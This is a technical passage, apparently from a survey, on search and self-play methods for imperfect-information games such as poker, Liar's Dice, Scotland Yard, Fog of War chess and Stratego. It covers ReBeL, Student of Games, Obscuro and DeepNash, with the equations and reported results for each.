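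A weaker requirement is that each decision, taken alone, agrees with some equilibrium. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* notes that this is enough in games where everyone sees the whole position, provided the equilibrium also prescribes good play in positions that the players would not normally reach. With hidden information it is not enough. A program that took its choice in room A from the first equilibrium and its choice in room B from the second would choose heads in both and lose every match to an opponent who always chose heads. Šustr and colleagues found this weakness in Online Outcome Sampling, a 2015 search method whose developers had described it as guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium. In two small games, an opponent could exploit it heavily.

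DeepStack's stored opponent values prevent this kind of mismatch. Suppose its first solution chose heads in room A and tails in room B. The values it stores for room A are then 1 for an opponent who chose heads and −1 for one who chose tails. When DeepStack re-solves room A, it has to keep the second value at −1, which it can do only by always choosing heads. The values for room B force tails in the same way. If the stored values for the two rooms came from different equilibria, the program would still lose, even if each list were correct by itself. Kovařík and colleagues add that a program may use any optimal value function but has to use the same one consistently.

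## Training the value vector by self-play, 2020–2026

DeepStack's developers generated poker situations at random, solved each one, and trained networks on the solutions. AlphaZero generated its own training positions by playing against itself, with a search before every move. Combining the two methods was difficult because AlphaZero's training relies on each position having one value, whatever the players' strategies. Pluribus avoided this problem by searching only during play, not during training, according to Meta AI's 2020 announcement of ReBeL (Recursive Belief-based Learning). ReBeL searches during both, and Brown and colleagues knew of no earlier program that did so for two-player zero-sum games in general.

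### ReBeL's training loop

In training, ReBeL moves from one public belief state (the public information plus both players' ranges) to the next. Both sides run the same program, so it can compute both ranges exactly. One game of self-play goes like this:

1. Start from the current public belief state, which at the beginning of a poker hand gives every pair of cards the same probability.
2. Build a subgame that stops at a fixed depth. In poker it stops at the end of the current betting round.
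3. Pick a random number between 1 and $T$, the number of CFR iterations.
4. Run CFR. On every iteration, work out the ranges at each leaf, run the value network on them, and pass the results up to get a value vector for the root.
5. On the iteration picked in step 3, play down the tree with the current strategies until reaching a leaf, and save the public belief state there.
6. After the last iteration, average the root's value vectors and add the result to the training data.
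7. Make the saved leaf the new root and return to step 2, until the game ends.

For a root $\beta$ and strategies $\sigma^t$ on iteration $t$, the training target in step 6 is

$$v(\beta)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}v^{\sigma^t}(\beta)$$

with one entry for each holding a player might have.

| | AlphaZero | ReBeL |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The board | A public belief state |
| Search | Monte Carlo tree search | CFR to a fixed depth |
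| Value target | The result of the game | The root's value vector, averaged over the search |
| Policy target | Each move's share of the visits | The average strategy at every public state in the subgame |
| Next position | The board after the chosen move | A leaf from a random iteration |

ReBeL's value targets come from its own searches, so at first they are mostly wrong. Only a search in the last betting round reaches the end of the hand, where the rules determine the winnings. The network learns those values first, then the values one step earlier, and so on back to the start of the hand. Brown and colleagues note that the program could instead train on the winnings from each game, as AlphaZero does. Those targets would be free of the network's errors, but luck would affect them much more.

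ReBeL's poker network has to learn six layers of values in this way, at the end of each of the first three betting rounds and at the start of each of the last three. DeepStack needed only three because it searched further ahead and solved from the turn to the end of the hand. Errors can build up at more points with the extra layers.

The policy network is optional. It supplies a starting strategy for CFR, which then needs fewer iterations than it would from a uniform strategy.

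### Random iterations and one exploring player

The random iteration in step 3 prepares the value network for the unusual ranges that come up mid-search. The table extends the earlier run of regret matching on the Rock-Paper-Scissors variant with a fifth iteration and player 2's best reply to each mix.

| Iteration | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Player 2's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | Rock |
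| 2 | 20% | 80% | 0% | Scissors |
| 3 | 87% | 13% | 0% | Paper |
| 4 | 47% | 19% | 33% | Rock |
| 5 | 51% | 38% | 11% | Paper |

The average of the five mixes is 48% Rock, 37% Paper and 16% Scissors. If ReBeL always took its next training position from the final average, the network would be trained on mixes close to that one and never on 20/80/0, which the search has to evaluate on its second iteration. Picking a random iteration gives every mix in the table an equal chance of becoming a training position.

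Self-play needs exploration to train the network on leaves that the current strategies never reach. If the network badly undervalued the position after a pot-sized bet, for example, self-play would never reach that position and correct the estimate. To prevent this, ReBeL picks one of the two players at random for each walk down the tree and has that player choose a random action 25% of the time.

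The other player does not explore, because CFR ignores leaves that the game reaches only if both players depart from their strategies. Training would still work if both explored, but the program would spend some of its time on those leaves.

Brown and colleagues' Theorem 2 assumes an idealized value function that stores the latest vector for every public belief state it has been trained on and returns 0 for all others. They prove that if the training loop runs enough times, with $T$ CFR iterations in each subgame, the error is at most $C/\sqrt{T}$ for any public belief state that could come up in play, where $C$ depends on the game. The proof works backward from the end of the game. CFR is deterministic, so once the values below a subgame have settled, every run produces the same ranges at its leaves, and random sampling eventually reaches all the ones that matter. The theorem shows that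 the training loop is sound, but not how well a network of a given size will learn, because a real network cannot store every case.

### Playing by a random iteration

ReBeL cannot compute the opponent's range exactly in a real match because the opponent's strategy is unknown. Assuming the opponent followed ReBeL's own average solution would amount to unsafe subgame solving.

Safe re-solving, as in DeepStack, limits what the opponent can win with each holding. According to Brown and colleagues, programs with such limits played worse in practice than programs using unsafe search, and no competitive program had used the limits throughout. The limits can also lead a program to public belief states that did not occur in its training.

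ReBeL adds no limits. During play, it runs the same procedure as in training, but without exploration. It picks a random iteration, assumes both players followed the strategies from that iteration, and starts its next search from the resulting ranges.

If player 2 does this with the five iterations above, two of them lead to Rock, two to Paper and one to Scissors. Player 2 therefore chooses Rock 40% of the time, Paper 40% and Scissors 20%, which is the equilibrium. The opponent could beat any single reply by predicting it, but does not know which iteration player 2 picked. The exact match after five iterations is a coincidence of this small game. After four, the replies are 50/25/25, and with more iterations they approach 40/40/20.

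Theorem 3 extends this to whole games. If the network's error is at most $\delta$ at every leaf and each search runs $T$ iterations, ReBeL's play is in expectation within

$$\delta C_1+\frac{C_2}{\sqrt{T}}$$

of an equilibrium, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the game. (The paper prints the second term as $\delta C_2/\sqrt{T}$, but the steps of its proof lead to the form given here.) The bound has the same shape as DeepStack's. Brown and colleagues point out that the result does not depend on how the network was trained, so DeepStack could have played this way too.

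A randomly chosen iteration may be an early one with a terrible strategy. ReBeL reduces this risk by using Linear CFR, which weights iteration $t$ in proportion to $t$, and by picking iterations with the same weights. With 1,000 iterations, the chance of picking one of the first 100 falls from 10% to about 1%.

### Narrowing the ranges the network sees

Brown and colleagues introduced CFR-AVG to reduce the variety of ranges that the network has to handle. It computes the ranges at the leaves from the average strategy so far. These ranges change less as the search goes on, so the network can specialize in a narrower set.

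CFR still needs the leaf values for the current iteration's strategy, and the network now returns values for the average. ReBeL recovers the former from two successive averages. If $\hat v(\bar\beta_t)$ is the network's output for the average ranges after $t$ iterations, the program uses

$$t\,\hat v(\bar\beta_t)-(t-1)\,\hat v(\bar\beta_{t-1})$$

For example, if a hand's value is 0.10 for the average of nine iterations and 0.12 for the average of ten, the tenth iteration alone counts as $10\times0.12-9\times0.10=0.30$.

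Nobody has proved that this shortcut is sound when the search stops early, but it helped in practice. Brown and colleagues trained two otherwise identical poker programs. The one with the shortcut beat Baby Tartanian8 by 9 ± 4 mbb/g, while the one using ordinary CFR-D lost to it by 10 ± 3 mbb/g. Against Slumbot, the two programs differed by 6 mbb/g, within the uncertainty. The results reported for ReBeL come from the program with the shortcut, which Theorem 3 does not strictly cover.

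### Why training on random ranges failed

Brown and colleagues compared self-play with random training data in turn endgame hold'em, a version of no-limit hold'em in which both players check or call through the first two betting rounds. This game has about $2\times10^{11}$ information sets even with fixed bets and stacks. They trained on varied stacks, bets and cards, then measured exploitability for one set of four face-up cards with 20,000 chips per player.

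The network trained by self-play produced a strategy about as exploitable as one computed with 125 iterations of CFR on the full game, which is near the low end of the number of iterations top poker programs run. A network trained on random public belief states learned nothing useful.

In Leduc hold'em and two bidding games, by contrast, Kovařík and colleagues reached very low exploitability with networks trained on ranges from random strategies. The number of holdings probably explains most of the difference. Suppose a program makes a random range by giving each holding an independent random weight between 0 and 1 and rescaling. With three holdings, as in Leduc, one has more than half of the probability in 50% of samples, so the ranges vary widely. With 1,000 holdings, the strongest 500 almost always have between 48% and 52% of the probability. In real play, a large raise can leave a player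 with mostly strong hands and a few bluffs, and the random ranges would include nothing like that for a network to train on.

Brown and colleagues compare random training to learning Go from boards with randomly placed stones. But their experiment did not test DeepStack's training method, which produced more varied ranges and grouped hands into clusters. DeepStack and Supremus both played well after training that way. The experiment shows that training on purely random ranges without grouping fails in a large game, and that self-play removes the need to design a better sampling procedure by hand.

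### Liar's Dice

ReBeL's second game was Liar's Dice, in which each player rolls some dice in secret. The players take turns making higher bids on how many of both players' dice show a certain face, until one of them challenges the last bid. The challenger wins if that bid was too high. The highest face is wild.

The game is small enough that exploitability can be computed. Brown and colleagues ran CFR and fictitious play on the whole game and compared them with ReBeL, which looked only two moves ahead. All the methods used 1,024 iterations.

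| Method | One die each, 5 faces | One die each, 6 faces | Two dice each, 3 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play, whole game | 0.024 | 0.039 | 0.057 |
| CFR, whole game | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ReBeL with fictitious play | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| ReBeL with CFR-D | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.017 |

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an exploitability of 0.024 means a perfect opponent would win about 51.2% of games. ReBeL's figures are upper bounds, because the researchers had to estimate its strategy by averaging 1,024 playthroughs. CFR on the whole game was about a tenth as exploitable, as expected when nothing is approximated, but it becomes impractical as games grow.

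### ReBeL at the poker table

ReBeL used much less poker knowledge than earlier programs. It did not group hands, used one network for the whole game, and learned the chances of winning after both players had bet everything, which other programs calculate in advance. But its developers chose a short list of bet sizes, which limited it to at most nine actions at each decision. If an opponent bet some other amount, ReBeL added that bet to its search.

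The table gives its results in mbb/g next to those of Libratus, with ranges of one standard error. (The paper labels them one standard deviation, but an appendix calls the range for the match with Kim a standard error.)

| Opponent | ReBeL | Libratus |
|---|---|---|
| Slumbot | 45 ± 5 | – |
| Baby Tartanian8 | 9 ± 4 | 63 ± 14 |
| Dong Kim | 165 ± 69 | 29 ± 78 |

Kim, a specialist in the heads-up game, had lost the least of the four professionals who played Libratus. He played 7,500 hands against ReBeL from home, at his own pace and up to four at a time. ReBeL's margin was 358 ± 188 before an adjustment for luck and 165 after it. The adjusted margin is 2.4 standard errors above zero, so ReBeL was very probably the better player, but the 95% interval is wide, from about 30 to 300.

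Kim's pay gave him only a limited reason to avoid large losses. He received a base of $1 a hand, adjusted by five cents for each big blind won or lost per hundred hands, but never less than $0.75. His pay reached that minimum at a loss of 50 mbb/g, so he earned the same for losing 165 as for losing 50. He did not know his exact adjusted score while playing.

The comparison with Libratus is mixed. ReBeL beat Kim by 136 mbb/g more than Libratus did, but the difference is only 1.3 standard errors. Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8 by 54 mbb/g more than ReBeL did, a difference of 3.7 standard errors. The local best response tester lost 881 ± 94 mbb/g to ReBeL and 383 ± 112 mbb/g to DeepStack.

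During play, ReBeL ran CFR on a single processor thread, averaged under two seconds per hand, and never took more than five seconds for a decision. Training took far more hardware, and generating the data was the bottleneck. One machine trained the networks, while 90 others with eight GPUs each (720 in all) played the games that supplied the data. The value network saw about 4.5 billion examples, many of them repeats.

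Brown and colleagues released ReBeL's code for Liar's Dice but not for poker. They worried that people would use the poker code to cheat, because ReBeL can work out a strategy for any stack and bet size within seconds, which earlier programs could not do. Without the code, other researchers had to rebuild the poker program to compare their own programs with it.

### Student of Games: a search tree that grows

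*Student of Games*, which appeared in 2021 and was published in *Science Advances* in 2023, presents a single algorithm for chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard. Its developers, mostly at DeepMind, included several of DeepStack's creators.

ReBeL searches every line of play to a fixed depth, which suits poker's short betting rounds. In chess or Go, a program has to look much further ahead along a few promising lines. Student of Games therefore uses growing-tree CFR, which begins with the current public state and the states one move ahead, then alternates between two phases:

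1. In the update phase, it runs CFR on the current tree, using the network's value vectors at the leaves.
2. In the expansion phase, it draws a possible situation from the ranges and plays down the tree from there. It chooses half of the moves with AlphaZero's selection rule and half with CFR's average strategy. When it reaches a public state outside the tree, it adds that state.

In chess and Go, the program adds only the move to which the network gives the highest probability, because one good move is enough. In games with hidden information, it adds all the moves, because good play may require choosing at random among several of them.

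The program can divide its time differently between CFR updates and tree expansion. In poker it expanded the tree only ten times and ran 100 CFR updates for each expansion, 1,000 in all. In Go it did ten expansions for each update, and up to 60,000 expansions in all.

Growing the tree takes a lot of computation in games with hidden information. Every CFR update reruns the network on all the leaves, so the number of network runs grows with the square of the number of iterations. In chess and Go, the program can store each leaf's value, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of iterations.

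The network outputs a value for every holding of both players and, for each holding of the player to move, a probability for every move. It learns from the self-play games to predict their results and the strategies that the searches computed. The program also saves some of the leaves that the network evaluated during search, solves each with a separate search, and trains the network on the resulting value vectors.

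Those separate searches also evaluate leaves, and the program saves some of these to solve too. If it saved them all, one search with hundreds of leaves would lead to hundreds more searches, each with hundreds of leaves, so it typically saves each new leaf with a probability of 10% or 20%.

### Safe search outside poker

Student of Games uses safe re-solving like DeepStack's instead of ReBeL's random iterations. Its developers say this lets it train with short searches and use much longer ones in a match, as AlphaZero does, whereas ReBeL's guarantee requires the same search in play as in training.

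DeepStack's version of re-solving relied on poker players taking turns and seeing every bet. In Scotland Yard, some moves are hidden, and the current public state may be missing from the previous search tree. When it is missing, Student of Games goes back to the nearest earlier state in that tree, re-solves from there, and grows the tree only below the current state.

Its developers prove that after one initial search and $D$ re-solving steps, exploitability is at most

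$$(5D+2)\left(F\epsilon+NU\sqrt{\frac{A}{T}}\right)$$

Here $F$ is the largest number of leaves in any search, $\epsilon$ the network's error, $N$ the largest number of information sets above the leaves, $U$ the largest difference in value between two strategies, $A$ the largest number of actions, and $T$ the number of iterations. With four re-solving steps, the multiplier in front is 22. Like DeepStack's bound, this one is too loose to give a useful figure for a large game.

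The researchers therefore measured exploitability directly in Leduc hold'em and on a small Scotland Yard map. A program that searches may play differently each time, so they assembled 50 complete strategies, starting each search from the results of the previous ones. Exploitability fell with more training and with longer searches, as the theorem predicts.

### What one algorithm achieved in four games

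The program was strong in all four games, but it was weaker than AlphaZero in chess and Go after training with a similar amount of hardware.

| Game | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8, four threads, one second per move | Student of Games stronger |
| Go | Pachi, 100,000 simulations | Student of Games more than 1,100 Elo points stronger |
| Go | AlphaZero, 8,000 simulations | 2 wins in 400 games |
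| Poker | Slumbot, 2019 version | Won by 7 ± 3 mbb/g |
| Scotland Yard | PimBot, 10 million simulations | Won 55% of games |

Two wins in 400 games correspond to a gap of about 900 Elo points, although so few wins make the estimate imprecise. Student of Games used 16,000 simulations in those games, twice as many as AlphaZero. Its developers estimate that it plays Go at the level of a top amateur, possibly a professional. The gap to AlphaZero was smaller in chess. The developers suspect that Monte Carlo tree search is more efficient than CFR when both players can see everything. Stockfish 8 was an old version that still had a hand-written evaluation, so the chess result is weak evidence of how the program would do against current engines.

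The poker margin was small but statistically clear after 3.1 million hands and an adjustment for luck. The ± 3 is a 95% confidence interval. The program considered only four or five actions at each decision, out of as many as 20,000. A local best-response tester that could only fold or call lost 434 mbb/g to the program, about the same as the tester had lost to DeepStack.

Scotland Yard is a different test from poker because its games are much longer than a poker hand and the hidden information changes with the players' own moves. One player, Mr. X, moves around a map of London in secret, and the detectives have 24 rounds to catch him. They see what kind of transport he takes each round but see his location only on certain rounds.

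PimBot, the best earlier program for Scotland Yard, samples possible locations for Mr. X and runs a tree search with hand-written rules. Student of Games beat it with only 400 simulations per search. PimBot did no better against Student of Games with ten million simulations than with one million. Strategy fusion could explain this, because extra samples do not correct it, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

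Student of Games has to list every holding that is consistent with the public state, which rules out games such as Stratego. Other researchers have used the design in games where the list is manageable. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes a program for competitive Pokémon battles that began as an adaptation of ReBeL and ended up close to Student of Games. In these battles, both players choose their moves at the same time and each turn has many random outcomes. To keep the ranges simple, the program assumes that the opponent knows the program's hidden choices. This makes the game harder than it really is, so the program plays cautiously and never exploits what the opponent does not know. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that ReBeL and Student of Games both apply AlphaZero's combination of search and a learned value to public belief states.

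### Cheaper training and better bets

ReBeL's training is slow because each search evaluates all its leaves on every iteration but adds only one example, the vector at the root, to the value network's training data.

Boning Li and Longbo Huang of Tsinghua University introduced TurboReBeL in 2026 to reduce this computation. *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) cites it under a title that gives the speed-up as 250 times. If that factor applied to all of ReBeL's data generation, three GPUs could do the work of 720 in the same time. Faster training does not by itself make a stronger player, so the speed-up is not evidence of better poker play.

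*Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a solver whose leaf network was trained by the same method. The solver splits each CFR iteration into seven stages, spreads most of them over five processor threads, and sends all the leaves to the GPU in one batch. On a tree with more than a billion possible histories, an iteration after the flop took about 50 milliseconds, 3.3 times faster than with one thread. A desktop machine can therefore run about 100 iterations in five seconds. The tests measured the solver's speed, not the network's accuracy.

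ReBeL used the same short list of bet sizes, as fractions of the pot, in every situation. *RL-CFR* (Li, Fang and Huang, 2024) improved on this by training a network to choose up to three bet sizes for each public state, in addition to folding, calling and going all-in. The network's reward was how much more CFR could win with the chosen bets than with a standard list. The choice depends only on the public state, not on the players' ranges, because the ranges change on every CFR iteration and changing the bets with them could keep CFR from converging.

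RL-CFR beat a rebuilt version of ReBeL by 64 ± 11 mbb/g over more than 600,000 hands, with no increase in solving time. This is a large gain from bet sizes alone, although the rebuilt ReBeL may have been weaker than the original.

### The best poker results as of 2026

Published results do not establish which program is strongest at heads-up no-limit hold'em. Most recent programs have played Slumbot, so their margins against it are the closest thing to a common measure.

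| Program | Year | Margin over Slumbot (mbb/g) | Meaning of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modicum | 2018 | 11 ± 9 | 95% interval |
| ReBeL | 2020 | 45 ± 5 | One standard error |
| Supremus | 2020 | 176 ± 44 | One standard error |
| Student of Games | 2021 | 7 ± 3 | 95% interval |
| RL-CFR | 2024 | 84 ± 17 | Not specified |

Supremus has the largest margin against Slumbot, and it trained on random situations instead of self-play. Its margin is 92 mbb/g larger than RL-CFR's, which is about two standard errors if RL-CFR's range is also one standard error. Slumbot may have changed between these matches, and the ranking of two programs can depend on the opponent, as it does for Libratus and ReBeL. A direct match between Supremus and RL-CFR would be better evidence, but neither paper reports one.

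## Games with too much hidden information to list, 2021–2026

DeepStack, ReBeL and Student of Games all evaluate a leaf with a value vector, which has 1,326 entries per player in Texas hold'em. In Stratego, each player secretly places 40 pieces of 12 types on 40 squares, and the number of different arrangements is

$$\frac{40!}{8!\;6!\;5!\;(4!)^3\;3!\;2!}\approx1.4\times10^{33}$$

The denominator contains factorials because pieces of the same type, such as the eight Scouts, can trade places without changing the arrangement. A network that returned a billion entries a second would need more than $10^{16}$ years to produce one value vector. Gabriele Farina, who helped build the program Ataraxos, said in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) that techniques developed for poker could not scale to Stratego.

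### Fog of War chess

Fog of War chess has far less hidden information than Stratego but still too much for the poker methods. Players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. There is no check, so a player can lose by leaving the king exposed to a piece they cannot see.

In Fog of War chess, a player can usually list every position consistent with what they have seen. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, report an average of about 17,000 such positions per move, and usually fewer than a million. But a poker solver has to include every combination of holdings consistent with the public state, which is at most 1.6 million in heads-up hold'em. Players in Fog of War chess share very little information, so the equivalent number can be enormous.

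Suppose both players advance all eight pawns until they block each other, then shuffle their other pieces on the three ranks behind. A player's bishops can stand on $12\times12$ pairs of squares, one light and one dark, and the queen, king, knights and rooks can occupy the remaining squares in about 13 million ways. That gives about 2 billion arrangements for one side and $4\times10^{18}$ for both.

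A solver cannot drop a position just because one player knows it is false, since the opponent may not know that the player has ruled it out. Zhang and Sandholm give an example with two positions, each after two moves by each side. Black has pushed two pawns in the first and brought the queen out to h4 in the second. A chain of nine steps connects them, and at each step one of the players cannot tell the two neighbouring positions apart. If the first position is the real one, everyone knows that the second is not, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on through eight levels. The statement is false at the ninth level, so a solver based on public states would have to include both positions.

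### Search without common knowledge

Zhang and Sandholm (2021), in *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, proposed knowledge-limited subgame solving, which cuts the chain short. It keeps only the positions the program considers possible and those the opponent might then consider possible. The solver changes the program's strategy only in the positions the program itself considers possible, and keeps it fixed in those the program has ruled out but the opponent might believe.

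This gives up the guarantee that re-solving provides. Suppose player 1 learns a number from 1 to 100 that has no effect on the payoffs. Both players then secretly choose heads or tails, and player 2 wins a point if the choices match and loses one otherwise. Player 1's rough strategy is to choose heads 52% of the time whatever the number is, which loses at most 0.04 points a game on average.

Now player 1 receives the number 37 and searches. The search treats the strategy for the other 99 numbers as fixed at 52% heads. The best correction is to choose tails every time with 37, which lowers the overall frequency of heads from 52% to 51.48%. But player 1 would make the same correction with every other number, and so would always choose tails. Player 2 can then win every game by always choosing tails too.

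Zhang and Sandholm prove that the method is safe if the program adds each solution to its stored strategy and uses it only in later games. The opponent's moves in the current game then don't affect which part of the strategy the program has corrected. They also tested the method without this precaution, starting from strategies they had weakened by requiring every action to be played some of the time.

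| Game | Exploitability before search | Exploitability after search |
|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 4 cards, random order | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Liar's Dice, one five-sided die each | 0.181 | 0.125 |
| Dark Hex, 2-by-2 board | 0.0683 | 0.0625 |
| Leduc hold'em | 0.0207 | 0.0191 |
| Matching game with 100 numbers | 0.0013 | 0.0098 |

Exploitability rose only in the last game, a toy game with chains of up to 99 steps. These games are all small enough to solve exactly, so the results are encouraging but may not hold in a game the size of chess.

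A 2021 program for Fog of War chess played at a strong amateur level. It lost 9–1 to Luis Chan, then the game's top-rated player on chess.com. It often gained an advantage but lost it in the endgame by playing too pessimistically.

### One move by Obscuro

Obscuro, the program Zhang and Sandholm introduced in 2025, uses a similar search with several improvements. For each move it does the following:

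1. List every position consistent with what it has seen.
2. Keep the relevant part of the search tree from its previous move. If this contains fewer than 256 of the listed positions, add others at random until it contains 256 or the list runs out.
3. Solve the resulting subgame with a fast variant of CFR, using a form of safe re-solving that compares the opponent's values with those from the previous search.
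4. While the solver runs, keep adding positions to the tree, mainly along lines that the current strategies favour.
5. When time runs out, play a move from the solver's latest strategy.

For each position it adds in step 2, the program assumes that the opponent can see the whole board. It also needs a value for the opponent's option of staying out of the subgame there. For this it uses an ordinary chess engine's score, capped so that the program's expected result is no better than it was on the previous move. The cap matters because a position that is winning for a player who can see the whole board may be of little use to one who cannot.

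Step 4 adapts growing-tree CFR from Student of Games. In Student of Games, both players explore as the tree grows, whereas in Obscuro one player explores and the other follows its current strategy. Obscuro also lets the solver change the program's strategy in positions where the 2021 method kept it fixed, so it can plan bluffs further ahead.

At five seconds per move, Obscuro's search tree grows to about a million positions and an average depth of 10.7 plies. Obscuro ran on a desktop computer with a six-core processor in its games against people, and it had no training phase of its own.

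### An ordinary chess engine at the leaves

Obscuro scores its leaves with Stockfish 14, whose neural network evaluates ordinary chess positions, and converts each score to a number between −1 and 1. In the 2021 version the conversion was $\tanh(x/6)$ for a lead of $x$ pawns, so a one-pawn lead was worth 0.17 and a nine-pawn lead 0.91. Larger leads added little, because the player was already almost certain to win.

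Each leaf gets a single number that ignores both players' ranges. Stockfish scores the leaf as if both players see the whole board from then on, so the search is open to strategy fusion, the error of letting a player act on information they do not have. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that such a search is not theoretically sound, but in 2021 they defended it on two grounds. First, they argued that the largest part of any sensible evaluation in this game is the balance of pieces, which both players know. Second, they argued that a deeper search lets the opponent respond in more ways before the leaf, which has much the same effect as Modicum's list of continuations.

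One of Obscuro's bluffs shows why the depth matters. White captures on d6 with a bishop that nothing protects. Black's queen could take it, but White's queen might be on d1, guarding the bishop out of Black's sight. If the search stopped right after the capture, Stockfish would score the position as if Black would take the undefended bishop. A search a few plies deeper includes Black's decision, which has to be the same wherever White's queen is. Taking the bishop then risks Black's queen, so the solver values the bluff correctly.

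A search of this depth cannot correct the evaluation of a long endgame. King against king is a draw in ordinary chess, so an ordinary engine's evaluation favours neither side. In Fog of War chess, however, one king can capture the other. Zhang and Sandholm prove that White can win more than half the time by moving at random between two squares if Black's king starts in the corner, White's king stands two squares away and it is White's move.

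### Obscuro's results

Zhang and Sandholm played Obscuro against versions of itself with one part removed or replaced, at five seconds per move.

| Change to the weaker version | Full program's score |
|---|---|
| Simple evaluation in place of Stockfish's | 81.9% |
| Randomizes freely among all the moves in its solution | 70.2% |
| Keeps part of its own strategy fixed, as in 2021 | 58.0% |
| Both players explore when the tree grows | 53.3% |
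| Gives equal weight to all the opponent's possible situations | 53.3% |

The evaluation made the largest difference. The simple version counted only the pieces and the number of squares each player could see. With this simple evaluation, Obscuro's search still scored 55% against the 2021 program, which used Stockfish, so the new search was also a large improvement.

The second row concerns how much a program should randomize. Obscuro plays its most probable move unless its solution appears safe, in which case it chooses among at most three moves. Some randomness is necessary because an opponent who could predict every move would effectively be playing ordinary chess against a player who could not see the board. But the solver's strategy fluctuates between iterations, so randomizing over all the moves in it would include some that are there only by chance.

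The full program scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the 2021 program. It then won 97 of 100 completed games against people with chess.com ratings from 1450 to 2006. Zhang and Sandholm excluded another 17 games, for reasons such as disconnections and opponents who were plainly losing on purpose.

In August 2024 Obscuro beat the top-ranked Fog of War player on chess.com, who was rated 2318, by 16 games to 4. They played ten games on each of two days, so the human could study the first ten overnight. Two equal players would produce a result this lopsided about 1.2% of the time. The 95% interval for Obscuro's winning rate is roughly 56% to 94%.

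Obscuro needs a complete list of possible positions and a good evaluator from a closely related game without hidden information. Stratego offers neither.

### DeepNash: a strategy without search

DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego by self-play and did not use search. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, left search out because every known search method had to estimate the opponent's private information from the public state, and Stratego has too many possibilities for that.

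Ordinary self-play can go round in circles in a game with hidden information. If a policy bluffs too much, its opponent learns to call, so the policy stops bluffing, the opponent stops calling, and bluffing pays again. DeepNash avoids this with Regularized Nash Dynamics (RNaD), the method that also trained the policies under SePoT and LAMIR. It charges each player for departing from a reference policy $\rho$. When player 1 takes action $a$ and player 2 takes action $b$, player 1's reward changes from $r$ to

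$$r-\eta\log\frac{\pi_1(a)}{\rho_1(a)}+\eta\log\frac{\pi_2(b)}{\rho_2(b)}$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the current policies and $\eta$ sets the size of the charge. The changed game has only one stable point, and learning settles there. That point then becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which both players choose heads or tails and player 1 wins a point if the choices match. At equilibrium each plays heads half the time. With $\eta=0.2$, the stable probabilities of heads, $p$ for player 1 and $q$ for player 2, satisfy

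$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{\rho_1}{1-\rho_1}+10(2q-1),\qquad \log\frac{q}{1-q}=\log\frac{\rho_2}{1-\rho_2}-10(2p-1)$$

where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reference probabilities of heads. Starting from a reference that almost always plays heads, three rounds give:

| Round | Player 1 plays heads | Player 2 plays heads |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 89.6% | 26.3% |
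| 2 | 47% | 39% |
| 3 | 48% | 50% |

DeepNash, which plays Stratego, has a neural network that outputs a policy and a single value for the position. DeepNash uses the value only in training. At each turn it runs the network once, removes very unlikely moves and some obvious mistakes, and picks at random from the rest.

In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and reached third place in the site's rankings. It also won more than 97% of its games against earlier programs. Sokota and colleagues, who built the rival program Ataraxos, point out that most strong players had left Gravon by then and that DeepNash's opponents did not know they were playing a program. In a demonstration at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

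### Search as one more training step

A poker program that solves a subgame may change its strategy completely, so it has to account for how the change affects the value of every possible hand. *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (2023) proposes a less ambitious goal for search, called update equivalence. The search should have the same effect as one more update of the kind that trained the policy, applied only to the current decision.

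A training update needs much less information than a solver. For each legal action, it needs only the average result, over everything the opponent might be holding, if the player takes that action and both players then follow their current policies. The program can estimate this average by sampling hidden states, without listing them all or computing a value for each one. It also doesn't need to work out what it would have done with other pieces, because the same rule would apply to those cases separately.

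This works only if the update is limited, because the numbers are correct for the current policies and become less accurate as the policies move away from them. Ataraxos limits the update with two penalties. Its new probabilities for the legal moves are the policy $\pi'$ that maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi'(a)\,\hat q(a)-\alpha\,\text{KL}(\pi',\rho)-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi',\pi)$$

Here $\hat q(a)$ is the estimated value of move $a$, and $\pi$ is the policy network's output. The reference policy $\rho$ picks a movable piece at random and then one of that piece's moves at random. The term $\text{KL}(\pi',\pi)=\sum_a\pi'(a)\log\frac{\pi'(a)}{\pi(a)}$ measures how far the new policy is from the network's, and is zero when they are equal. The solution is

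$$\pi'(a)\propto\left[e^{\hat q(a)}\,\rho(a)^{\alpha}\,\pi(a)^{\beta}\right]^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

with $\alpha=0.002$ and $\beta=0.02$. In this invented example, $\rho$ gives all three moves the same probability:

| Move | Network's probability | Estimated value | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.10 | 30.5% |
| B | 30% | 0.13 | 63.5% |
| C | 10% | 0.10 | 6.0% |

B's advantage of 0.03, equal to 1.5 percentage points in the chance of winning, doubles the probability that the program plays it. A program that played the move with the highest value would play B every time, and an opponent could learn to expect it.

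The Rock-Paper-Scissors variant shows why single numbers are enough here. At the equilibrium mix of 40/40/20, every choice is worth 0, so the one-ply search in the earlier example could not tell one strategy from another. The update starts from the network's policy, so it does not have to find the mix from the values alone. If the network already plays 40/40/20, the update returns 39.5/39.5/21, because the reference policy pulls it slightly toward the uniform mix. A perfect opponent could win less than 0.03 points a game against this mix, compared with a full point against a player who always chose Rock.

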